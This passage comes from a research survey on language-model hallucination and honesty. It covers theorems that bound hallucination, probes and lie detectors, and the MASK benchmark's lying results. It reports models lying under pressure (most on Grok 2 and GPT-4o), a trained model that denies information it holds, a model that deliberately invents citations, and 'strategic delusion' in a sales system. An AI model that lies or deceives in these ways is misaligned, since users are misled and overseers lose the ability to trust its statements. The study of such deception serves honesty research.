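Das and Srivastava call this probability the innovation rate. They keep most of Kalai and Vempala's framework but drop calibration, and they prove that innovation almost characterizes hallucination. One direction is immediate because error-free data contain no false statements, so a model that hallucinates also innovates.

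For the other direction, suppose that there are at most *K* facts and |*U*| unseen statements. If a model innovates, it hallucinates with a probability of at least

$$1-\frac{K}{|U|}.$$

The word "almost" is needed because a model's only new statement could happen to be true. Take 1,000 facts, a billion unseen statements and a model that gives 10 per cent of its probability to unseen statements. Das and Srivastava's theorems then guarantee the following:

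| Minimum share of output that is false | Probability that this holds |
|---|---|
| Above zero | At least 99.9999% |
| About 0.01% | At least 99.9999% |
| 9.999% | At least 99% |

The second guarantee is so weak because it has to cover a model that puts nearly all of its 10 per cent on one statement, which has a one in a million chance of being true. If a model spreads its probability widely, almost all of the 10 per cent is sure to fall on false statements.

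Most of this result follows from the equal-likelihood assumption. If at most 1,000 of a billion unseen statements are true, and all are equally likely to be true, each has at most a one in a million chance of being true. Any new statement is then almost certainly false, however the model arrived at it. The proof of the first guarantee picks a new statement that the model might produce and applies this probability to it. By the standard used for the other claims, this is close to trivial, although the theorem establishes that calibration is unnecessary once a model says anything new.

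Das and Srivastava also consider a weaker assumption, in which an unseen statement may be up to *r* times as likely to be true as the average one. If *r* is 1,000, some statements can have a one in a thousand chance of being true, and the third guarantee falls from 9.999 to 9 per cent. If *r* is 100,000, the chance can be one in ten, and this theorem gives no guarantee at the 99 per cent level. A sum that the model has worked out correctly is certain to be true. Allowing for that would require an *r* of about a million, and none of the guarantees would remain.

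In one experiment, Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. A human and four language models then judged the output, and innovation closely tracked hallucination. The judges decided only whether each text was a review, and nobody checked whether its claims were true, so the experiment measured whether new text was coherent.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that equal likelihood leaves almost no room for scientific discovery, since a discovery is a true statement absent from the data. They replace the assumption with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. If each of these has an even chance of being true, a model that draws on them makes one discovery per hallucination on average. If each has a one in five chance, the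 model averages one discovery per four hallucinations.

They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, using datasets with different singleton rates. More singletons led to more discoveries, which they counted by checking the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. So a calibrated model's new statements need not be almost all false. If the model gives a total probability of 0.2 to unseen statements, and each is as likely to be true as false, only about 0.1 goes to false ones.

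### Facts without a floor

Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts that follow from rules, but models can still get such facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted one. Using a better model fixed this error, but it would not help with an unknown birthday.

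There is also no substantial floor on hallucination for facts that nearly always appear more than once in the training data. Models are known for inventing references to articles, but Kalai and Vempala point out that real articles usually appear in several places, including indexes and their authors' websites. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and the inventions must have another cause, such as limited model capacity. For posts about who ate what and where, Kalai and Vempala imagine that half might appear only once. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the posts of this kind that it writes.

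They mention further limits. Real facts overlap. For example, a report that Alexa Wilkins ate at a restaurant last Tuesday implies that she has eaten there at some point. Real documents also contain many facts, which might make hallucination less common than the theorem suggests.

Good prediction does not by itself force a model to hallucinate either. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that writes only the word "yay" 99 per cent of the time and otherwise copies another language model. It hallucinates less than 1 per cent of the time, yet its training loss is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per document higher than the other model's, which is little for a long text. The lower bound on hallucination does not apply to this model because it is badly calibrated.

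Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample to general inevitability is a system that combines a database with a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never states anything false. Its abstentions would count as hallucinations only under a definition as strict as that of Xu and colleagues.

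The proof depends on calibration, so even "only for base models" describes its scope too broadly. A base model would make no errors if it recited error-free data or matched the source exactly, though Kalai and colleagues note that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data. Further training does not remove the floor if the model stays calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Deployed models can therefore fall below the floor, but the theorem does not establish whether they do. Kalai and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to benchmarks that reward guessing.

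### Reducing hallucination by adding miscalibration

If miscalibration lets a model's hallucination rate fall below the singleton rate, developers might miscalibrate models on purpose. Miao and Kearns (2025) tried this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using models whose training data they controlled.

Miao and Kearns first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training example listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, a genre and a year. They drew 10,000 examples for each model and varied how often facts were repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of the models' generated lists that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

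A well-calibrated model would have had to hallucinate much more than 50 per cent of the time at the upper end. The bigram models avoided this because their miscalibration rose too. They also made errors unrelated to missing facts, since after a director's name such a model can pick a genre that belongs to one of the director's other films. Models that used more of the preceding text memorized more and hallucinated less, so the singleton rate alone does not determine the error rate.

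Miao and Kearns then gave extra weight to some training examples, which left the singleton rate unchanged but made the model overconfident about those examples. In some cases, extra weight on 312 of 5,000 examples halved the hallucination rate. When they gave all examples the same extra weight, the effect disappeared.

They repeated the experiment with four small transformers, which they trained further on 10,000 invented biographies, each with seven details such as a birth date and an employer. In T5-Small, with a singleton rate of 27.65 per cent, they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times towards the end of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40 per cent. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but it kept improving slowly in a model that had ordinary training throughout.

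Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models, which improved by 8 to 10 per cent when the repetition came early. Repetition at both stages helped none of them. These results are consistent with the theorem, because a model must be miscalibrated to fall below the floor, but miscalibration does not guarantee that it will. A model can also be miscalibrated by being overconfident about false statements.

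When Das and Srivastava repeated the first type of experiment with invented biographies, every new statement was false, so innovation and hallucination rates were identical. They concede that this "might have been expected beforehand", since the details in the data were random. Such experiments test whether models behave as the theorem predicts when its assumptions hold, but they provide little evidence about how often those assumptions hold for real facts. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may mention the repeated facts too often, and that repetition could impair its ability to learn rules.

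### Confident errors from limited memory

The database in the counterexample can store every required answer, whereas the models in Guo and Li's theorem have too little memory to separate the known facts perfectly from plausible non-facts.

The theorem gives the memory needed for a given error rate and also describes how confident the errors are. The model gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1, and the training loss penalizes low confidence in facts and high confidence in non-facts. Guo and Li prove that the most efficient strategy for a model with too little memory is to give every fact the same high confidence, give some non-facts exactly that confidence, and give the rest zero, rather than forget some facts or be unsure about many statements.

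If the model has 10 bits of memory per fact, and there are a million facts and a billion plausible non-facts, it is as confident about roughly 977,000 of the non-facts as it is about the facts. A developer cannot remove these errors by requiring higher confidence, because any threshold that excludes them also excludes all the facts.

Kalai and Vempala describe a different cause of error. In their theorem, a calibrated model errs because it gives probability to facts it has never seen, and abstaining on unfamiliar questions would prevent these errors. Guo and Li's model is already allowed to reject anything unfamiliar, but it lacks the memory to recognize everything that is unfamiliar.

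The theorem is exact only in the limit, as the number of facts grows and their share of all plausible statements shrinks to zero. Real training may also fail to find the most efficient strategy. In Guo and Li's experiments, small transformers trained to memorize 15,145 random strings came fairly close, using about 12 per cent more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. When they trained a small part of the larger model Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 identification numbers, the excess was 14 to 22 per cent.

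Even in a model with billions of parameters, only some of the memory is available for arbitrary facts. The small transformers that Guo and Li trained stored almost 2 bits per parameter, while Qwen3.5-2B stored only 0.17 to 0.27. They suggest that language and reasoning take priority in ordinary training because they reduce the loss more than isolated facts do.

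## Statements contrary to the model's own beliefs

The model in Guo and Li's theorem is exactly as confident about some non-facts as about the facts it has stored. If that confidence amounts to belief, the model is sincere when it states a non-fact. It then does not hallucinate under the third definition, which counts only statements that go against what the model itself believes. Write *s* for a statement and ¬*s* for its negation. A model hallucinates in this sense when

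$$\text{it asserts } s\quad\text{and}\quad\text{it believes }\neg s.$$

The definition does not depend on whether *s* is true. A model can believe *s*, disbelieve it or have no view, and *s* can be true or false, which gives six combinations.

| The model's attitude | *s* is false | *s* is true |
|---|---|---|
| Believes *s* | Honest mistake | Sincere true statement |
| Has no view | Wrong guess | Lucky guess |
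| Believes ¬*s* | Knowing falsehood | True statement that the model disbelieves |

Hallucinations are all the statements in the false column under the ground-truth definition, and all those in the bottom row under the belief definition. The word "asserts" excludes cases such as a villain's speech that a model writes for a novel, because the model does not assert what the villain says.

### Honesty and truthfulness

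Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, set out the difference between saying what is true and saying what one believes. In their terms,

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{truthful:}&\quad \forall s\ (\text{states}(s)\Rightarrow \text{true}(s)),\\
\text{honest:}&\quad \forall s\ (\text{states}(s)\Rightarrow \text{believes}(s)),\\
\text{undeluded:}&\quad \forall s\ (\text{believes}(s)\Rightarrow \text{true}(s)).
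\end{aligned}$$

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. A system that has no beliefs and makes no statements is trivially honest, undeluded and truthful.

Honesty in this sense requires a model to state only what it believes. A guess fails this strict version of the belief standard, because the model believes neither the statement nor its opposite. A lenient version rules out only statements that the model disbelieves, so it allows guesses. The two versions therefore classify every case in the middle row of the table differently.

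Evans and colleagues recommend that standards for AI systems require truthfulness, not just honesty. To check honesty, an inspector has to know what the system believes, and a developer could build a system whose beliefs nobody can identify. They also warn of "strategic delusion". If training rewards a sales system for false claims about a product but penalizes it for dishonesty, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the claims. Several people can also share responsibility for a falsehood, as when a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats a claim that her colleagues know is false.

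For these reasons they define an AI "lie" as a false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. This definition doesn't mention belief, so the deluded sales system's false statement counts as a lie under it but as an honest mistake in the table above.

A model can also mislead people while asserting only things it believes, which the belief definition does not cover. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive without stating a falsehood.

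### Finding out what a model believes

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter, because keeping track of what is true might help a system predict words well. They are replying to critics who hold that a model cannot believe anything because it only predicts the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise reject the argument that training on next-word prediction prevents models from representing the world.

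Evans and colleagues expect that a good method of ascribing beliefs to a system would predict what the system does where it acts competently, and would correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. In practice, researchers look at a model's answers, the probabilities it assigns or its internal activity to judge what it believes.

The simplest way to identify a model's belief is to ask a neutral question several times and treat a stable answer as the belief. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that this works. A model can answer a question about its beliefs without inspecting its internal state, by producing a reply that suits its training. People's actions also give evidence of their beliefs, since someone who keeps buying shares presumably expects them to rise. But a language model's behaviour consists of text, and anything in the prompt can influence it, so no question is entirely neutral.

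Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide evidence on the other side. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 responses, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the responses, could predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable.

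Capable models behave as if they had degrees of belief, at least about yes-or-no questions, but these beliefs can change within a conversation. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities depended on the reasoning the model had just written. A model's answer in one conversation may therefore not reveal what it believes in another.

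A model computes a probability for every possible next token, but this measures how likely a text is to continue in a certain way, not how likely it is to be true. After "The Moon is made of", a model might give "cheese" a high probability because people often write that. Researchers can get around this by asking the model how likely a statement is to be true. In the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, one such answer had over 90 per cent of the predictive value of all the other responses together.

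We still need a rule for converting probabilities into beliefs. Suppose a model believes a statement if it assigns it a probability of at least 90 per cent, and disbelieves it at 10 per cent or less. If the model guesses Ida Brandt's birthday with every date equally likely, its answer contradicts its beliefs, because each date has a probability below 1 per cent. If it guesses evenly on a yes-or-no question, each answer has a probability of 50 per cent, so the model neither believes nor disbelieves the one it gives. One way to treat the two guesses alike is to say that a model disbelieves an answer only if it assigns some other answer a much higher probability.

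### Reading beliefs from internal activity

A probe is a small program that uses the numbers a model computes while processing a statement to predict whether the statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt two kinds of probe for Meta's LLaMA 30B model.

They trained the first kind on statements labelled true or false. It correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about scientific facts, a subject it had not been trained on. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than chance. Adding both the original scientific facts and negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 per cent.

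The second kind of probe needs no labels and searches for a signal that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. It was 50 to 57 per cent accurate, because it had usually learned only which sentences contained a negation.

Better training might fix these failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann also have a more general objection. On uncontroversial statements, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed", and a probe may detect either. Requiring the outputs to obey the laws of probability does not separate them, since for any property *P*,

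$$\Pr(s\wedge P)+\Pr(\neg s\vee\neg P)=1.$$

Even a probe that detects truth perfectly might not reveal a model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's tips. These forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle neither believes them nor acts on them. Similarly, a signal counts as a model's belief only if the model uses it.

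*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) cites other probes that generalize well across datasets. It acknowledges that a model's own beliefs are hard to separate from commonly held ones, but argues that its results are valuable whoever holds the beliefs. This is a fair reply if the aim is to detect false statements, but it does not help the belief definition, which depends on whether the probe has found the model's own beliefs.

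In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models role-playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested did not reliably flag the falsehoods. If the character's beliefs count as the model's, however, the responses were sincere and the probes had no lies to detect.

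Training a model to say something false creates a similar difficulty. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model that has learned to call the sky green may believe it or may only have acquired a reflex. They therefore trained 13 models that mention their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. One of them translates a user's sentence into French with feminine endings because it takes the user to be a woman, but denies having any information about her gender when she asks directly.

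Detectors based on internal activity or output probabilities had a median accuracy of 81 to 85 per cent, averaged over lies and honest answers, when a prompt had induced the lies. Their median accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent on the specially trained models (chance is 50 per cent). A detector that read the written reasoning reached 82 per cent, but Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose beliefs appeared in that reasoning. They acknowledge that the procedure is somewhat circular, since proving that a model holds the contrary belief is already a form of lie detection.

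### Measuring lies under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, rely on consistent answers. They define lying as making a statement *S* that differs from one's belief *B*, with the intent that someone should accept *S* as true. Their 1,500 examples each concern a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and the test has three steps:

1. A prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Another language model extracts *S* from the reply.
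2. In a neutral setting, the model answers the question three times, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers are consistent, they give *B*. Otherwise the model has no belief.
3. A program compares *S* with *B* to measure honesty, and *B* with the truth to measure accuracy.

A model that believes the misprint about Ida Brandt and repeats it under pressure would be inaccurate but honest. Evasive replies don't count as lies, and neither do replies where the model has no belief. One group of examples has no neutral questions because the prompt supplies the fact.

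The table gives results for four of the models, as percentages of examples. They are a record of early 2025.

| Model | Honest | Lies | Evades or has no belief | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

Grok 2 had accurate beliefs on nearly three quarters of the examples but lied on most of them. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

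The honesty score is 100 minus the percentage of lies, so a model can score well by knowing little. Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4, although the Claude model was openly honest more than three times as often. To check whether this explains the negative trend, Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no belief. The correlation weakened but did not disappear.

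Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside the role it had been playing, whether its statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 per cent of cases, which suggests that the test finds contradictions between what a model says and what it would say elsewhere. Intent is less certain, because they build it into the scenarios and do not check for it. When a model writes disinformation at a user's request, it may not be asserting anything to that user.

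Newer models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports MASK honesty rates of 95.4 per cent for that model, 90.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic calculates the rate as Ren and colleagues do, Mythos Preview lied on fewer than 5 per cent of examples.

A test that counts how often a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressed to lie does not measure how often the model is wrong without that pressure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model makes up factual claims slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8 but is more accurate overall. A model can do both by answering more questions, and the test would not detect either change.

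### Lying and hallucination as probabilities

*Can LLMs Lie?* separates the two by what the prompt asks for. If *P*(truth) is the total probability that a model gives to correct answers, then

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{hallucination})&=1-P(\text{truth}),\\
P(\text{lying})&=1-P(\text{truth}\mid\text{lying intent}).
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.03 when told to lie. Its hallucination probability is 0.05 and its lying probability is 0.97.

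Both formulas compare the model's reply with the truth. Belief is relevant only because the second formula is meant for questions to which the model knows the answer. Without that restriction, the formula can misclassify lies. Suppose a model believes the misprint and, when told to lie, gives Ida Brandt's real birthday. The formula counts this reply as truth, although it contradicts the model's belief. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) includes the restriction in its definition of a lie, which requires that the model had instructions to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right.

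The experiments in *Can LLMs Lie?* support distinguishing lies from ordinary errors. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions it rarely got wrong but almost always answered falsely when told to lie. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, reduced false answers under that instruction to about the model's usual error rate. With 20 heads off, the model correctly called Jeff Bezos the founder of Amazon when asked for made-up answers about him.

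The model also seemed to form its lies before it began to reply. When it answered falsely about Australia's capital, its middle layers predicted "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at the formatting tokens that precede the reply. The researchers did not find this use of the formatting tokens when the model told the truth. However, the model had been asked to lie, and a model that deceives for other reasons may work differently.

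### Errors with too much confidence

Yona and colleagues combine truth and belief by counting as hallucinations only errors stated without appropriate qualification. They want a model's wording to reflect its internal confidence, which they measure by how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. This measure is close to the consistency test for belief.

Yona and colleagues sometimes use "without appropriate qualification" to mean that the model states the error without hedging, and sometimes to mean that it expresses more confidence than it has. The table applies both readings to the example of Ida Brandt, whose birthday is 9 October.

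| Internal state | The model's words | Flat error? | Overstated error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% sure of the misprint | "9 November" | Yes | No |
| Pure guess | "2 May" | Yes | Yes |
| Pure guess | "Probably 2 May" | No | Yes |
| Pure guess | "I don't know, but say 2 May" | No | No |
| Pure guess | "9 October" | No | No |

The two readings differ most clearly when the model believes a misprint. Its wording matches its confidence, so it has overstated nothing, but the user still gets a wrong date with no warning. In their introduction, Yona and colleagues distinguish such "honest mistakes" as errors that only more knowledge can fix. Later they write that "a confident error remains an hallucination (albeit a faithful one)", which is the flat-error reading.

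The choice affects what their proposal can achieve. They argue that a model can in principle learn to report its confidence faithfully, because doing so depends only on its internal state. A model that succeeded completely would make no overstated errors, but it would still make flat errors wherever it was sure and wrong. Their number depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

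Current models do overstate their confidence. Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 "confidently stated an answer about which it was in fact unsure". On both readings, these answers were hallucinations if they were wrong but not if they were right, although the model misrepresented its confidence just as much either way. The mixed definition requires an error, so it excludes lucky guesses like the one in the last row.

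### What users call hallucination

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts, a standard example of hallucination. MASK would record that the model had no belief about the date and so could not have lied. Ren and colleagues deliberately define lying so that it is distinct from hallucination. Defining hallucination as a statement contrary to the model's own beliefs would therefore exclude the birthday example, along with out-of-date answers that match the model's beliefs.

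Some falsehoods that look like hallucinations may contradict what the model believes. One model that Cooney and colleagues trained invents academic references on AI safety, and its written reasoning shows that it does so deliberately. A user who looked up such a reference would find nothing, just as with a reference that a model had guessed. Some evidence also comes from models without such training. Levinstein and Herrmann describe an earlier study in which probes trained without labels were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, which would mean that models sometimes contradict what they internally represent as true. But their own probes of that kind did little better than chance, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

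In the earlier example of 1,000 birthday questions, the result depends on how guesses are treated. The model repeats 40 misprints and guesses 200 dates, so about 239 of its answers are false. If a guess involves no belief, none of the 1,000 answers contradicts one, and the model never hallucinates under the belief definition. Evans and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a model may state only what it believes. All 200 guesses violate that standard, including any that happen to be right. Repeating the 40 misprints violates neither standard, because the model believes them.

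## Whether inevitability carries over to beliefs

A model can give many wrong birthdays without contradicting its own beliefs, so a proof that false statements are inevitable does not by itself show that a model must contradict its beliefs. Kalai and Vempala suggest in a remark that their bound extends to "lying". Yona and colleagues argue that a model can in principle always report its own confidence faithfully. Two further arguments, one about sampling and one about a question that refers to its own answer, are original to this report. They use published definitions and a known logic puzzle, but they are not published theorems.

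### The remark about lying

Kalai and Vempala's remark is a short paragraph in their survey of earlier work. Spelled out, it runs:

1. The training data contain only facts.
2. A model lies if it states something that disagrees with its training data.
3. If the data contain only facts, every false statement disagrees with them.
4. So a lower bound on false statements is also a lower bound on lies.

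They credit Evans and colleagues with distinguishing factuality from "truthfulness (i.e., honesty)", but Evans and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. In the remark, the training data stand in for the model's beliefs.

The third step fails for people who do not appear in the training data. Suppose Ida Brandt's brother was born on 17 June, no training document gives a date for him, and the model outputs 2 May. The answer is false and unsupported, but it contradicts nothing in the data.

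This exception matters because the theorem is about exactly these errors. In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that all statements absent from the data are equally likely to be true. A statement that contradicts error-free data has no chance of being true, so if one absent statement contradicted the data, no absent statement could be true and no facts would be missing. Therefore, whenever some facts are missing, none of the false statements the theorem counts contradicts the data, and the rate of false statements may be 20 per cent while the rate of contradictions is zero.

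The later birthday theorem does allow errors that contradict the training data, since a model could get Einstein's birthday wrong. But the calibrated model that memorizes known birthdays and guesses the others comes close to the theorem's lower bound on errors without contradicting its training data.

"Disagrees with" can be read more charitably as "has no support in". Kalai and Vempala may well have meant this, since just before the remark they write that open-domain hallucinations are "not factually grounded in its training data". On this reading, the third step is correct because correct data cannot support a false statement, which is the reason Kalai and colleagues gave in 2025.

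Even so, the conclusion is about what the data support, not what the model believes. If a model believes only what its data support, it would not believe the date it gives for Ida Brandt's brother, and stating that date would violate the strict standard of honesty. But this would not be enough for a hallucination under the belief-based definition, which requires the model to believe the date is wrong.

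### Sampling from 365 birthdays

A model that treats belief as a matter of probability might meet this requirement. The argument has four premises:

1. A model disbelieves an answer if it gives it a probability of at most 10 per cent.
2. About some people's birthdays, the model considers all 365 dates equally likely.
3. It draws its answer at random, giving each date as often as it considers that date correct.
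4. It has to name a date, and naming one counts as asserting it.

Whichever date the model gives, it assigns a probability of 364/365, or 99.7 per cent, to that date being wrong. In the example of 1,000 birthday questions, all 200 guesses therefore contradict the model's beliefs, including any that happen to be right.

For other distributions, write *q*(*a*) for the probability that the model gives to answer *a*. The share of its answers that it disbelieves is

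$$\sum_{a:\,q(a)\leq 0.1}q(a).$$

The table compares this with a model that always gives the answer it considers likeliest.

| The model's probabilities | Disbelieved if drawn at random | Disbelieved if likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| 365 dates, all equal | 100% | 100% |
| One date 12%, the others equal | 88% | 0% |
| One date 70%, the others equal | 30% | 0% |
| Yes 95%, no 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Yes 50%, no 50% | 0% | 0% |

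Choosing the most likely answer solves the problem only if some answer is likely enough. If 365 dates are equally likely, the model would name the same date every time. It would be wrong just as often, even though it would no longer be calibrated and the lower bound on its errors would therefore no longer apply.

The result depends largely on the first premise. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. If ties count as honest, every one of the 365 dates is an honest answer, and the 100 per cent in the first row becomes zero. Ren and colleagues' consistency test would almost always find no belief, and hence no lie, because three random dates agree only once in 133,225 attempts. A model that always picked the same date would pass the test, and that date would count as its belief even though the model gives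 it a probability of only 0.3 per cent.

The third premise equates how often a model says something with how strongly it believes it. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that we cannot assume this because output probabilities also reflect ways of speaking. A model that is certain a coin landed on heads might divide its output evenly among twenty ways of saying so. Each sentence would have a probability of 5 per cent, although the model would be certain of all of them. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by measuring calibration over pieces of information instead of wordings. But their definition still compares the model's output with the source of its training data, not with the model's beliefs.

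Whether a date counts as an assertion depends on what the user asked for. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, study sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which the philosopher G. E. Moore noted can be true but sound absurd. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, while people who read it aloud do not. Zheng and colleagues asked 12 models whether such a sentence made sense. The models accepted it 40 percentage points more often when the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet than when she was asserting it. The difference was 53 points when the models reasoned before answering.

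Sampling can make a model state a date it doesn't believe, which puts it in the position of Moore's speaker, who says, "His birthday is 2 May, but I don't believe that it is." If the user has asked for a guess, the model can give a date without implying that it believes it, so there is no conflict. But Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to give a date only if it knew, so a reply with a date did imply knowledge.

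That instruction also left the model free not to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests specify how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is one half, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing among 365 dates then has an expected score of about −0.99. If wrong answers lose no points, the same guess has an expected score slightly above zero, so the model scores best by stating a date it almost certainly disbelieves. It could also state the date with its probability, although Kalai and colleagues think that "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th" would be unnatural.

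Unlike the diagonal argument and the remark about lying, the sampling argument therefore gives a rate at which a model's answers contradict its beliefs. If 20 per cent of questions concern people about whom the model has no information, 20 per cent of its answers contradict its beliefs. This holds only if the model must answer every question and if assigning a low probability to an answer counts as disbelieving it.

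### Matching words to an internal state

Yona and colleagues argue from three premises that faithful reporting is feasible. Faithfulness requires the model's words to match its own confidence, not the world. A computer can work out that confidence from the model's weights. Developers can in principle get the model to put into words whatever a computer can work out from those weights. Yona and colleagues call faithful reporting "a fully observable, closed-loop problem", unlike matching an infinite world.

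They define a model's confidence in an answer *A* by sampling *k* further answers to the same question:

$$\mathrm{conf}(A)=\frac{\text{number of further answers compatible with }A}{k}.$$

The model's confidence in *A* is compared with the decisiveness of the wording, which is the probability a reader would give to *A* from the wording alone. Faithfulness is 1 minus the difference between the two, averaged over the claims in a response. A model that is 98 per cent confident in the misprint about Ida Brandt and states it flatly scores about 0.98, although the date is wrong. If a model guesses among 365 dates and states its guess flatly, it scores close to zero, even if the guess is right.

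The diagonal argument does not apply when hallucination means saying something the model disbelieves. The argument changes the truth but leaves the model as it was, so it cannot turn a statement the model believes into one it disbelieves. Model A, which calls 7 prime, is wrong in a world constructed to make 7 composite, but it still believes what it says.

A program can be built to meet this requirement. Any program that computes a probability for each possible answer to a question can be extended to print the most likely answer and its probability. If those probabilities are the program's beliefs, its output matches them on every prompt, even in a world defined so that every answer it prints is false. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* similarly describes honesty, in contrast to truthfulness, as "always attainable, even for real, epistemically limited agents". It also notes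 that developers may have no direct access to an agent's beliefs, so the existence of an honest model does not mean that they can recognize or train one.

Under the sampling definition, adding a mechanism for reporting confidence changes the system whose confidence is being measured. Suppose a model answers 9 October 60 per cent of the time, 9 November 25 per cent and 2 May 15 per cent. A program samples the model 100 times and reports the most common date as "about 60 per cent likely". This describes the original model well, but the program will name 9 October almost every time it runs. By the formula, the program's own confidence is therefore close to 1, and its faithfulness is only about 0.6.

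The program can fix this by picking one of the 100 answers at random and reporting how common that answer was. It then names 9 October about 60 per cent of the time and gives it a probability of about 60 per cent, with a typical sampling error of 5 percentage points. So the feasibility claim also holds under this definition, apart from an error that more samples can reduce, but the program has to generate many extra answers to each question.

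The claim does not establish that a model can do this without looking at samples of its answers. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the ways of wording it, and a model that writes one token at a time does not have to compute that sum. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could describe the range of answers they might give, for instance that the main city of France is probably Paris but could be Marseille. Even the reasoning models of the time struggled. Models could produce good descriptions when they were first given a set of their own sampled answers to summarize.

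The stronger idea, which researchers call privileged access, is that a model can report on its internal states in ways an outside observer of its behaviour could not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, finds the evidence mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour seemed to draw on information its behaviour did not reveal. In another, models' judgements about grammar tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues found models were no better at predicting the randomness setting of their own sampling than that of other models.

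*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable. The study altered models' hidden states without changing the visible text, and traced a causal path from the alteration to the model's report of it. It also counts a report as introspective only if the report does not rest on the model's earlier outputs. A report that summarizes the model's own samples fails this requirement, but Yona and colleagues' definition of faithfulness has no such requirement.

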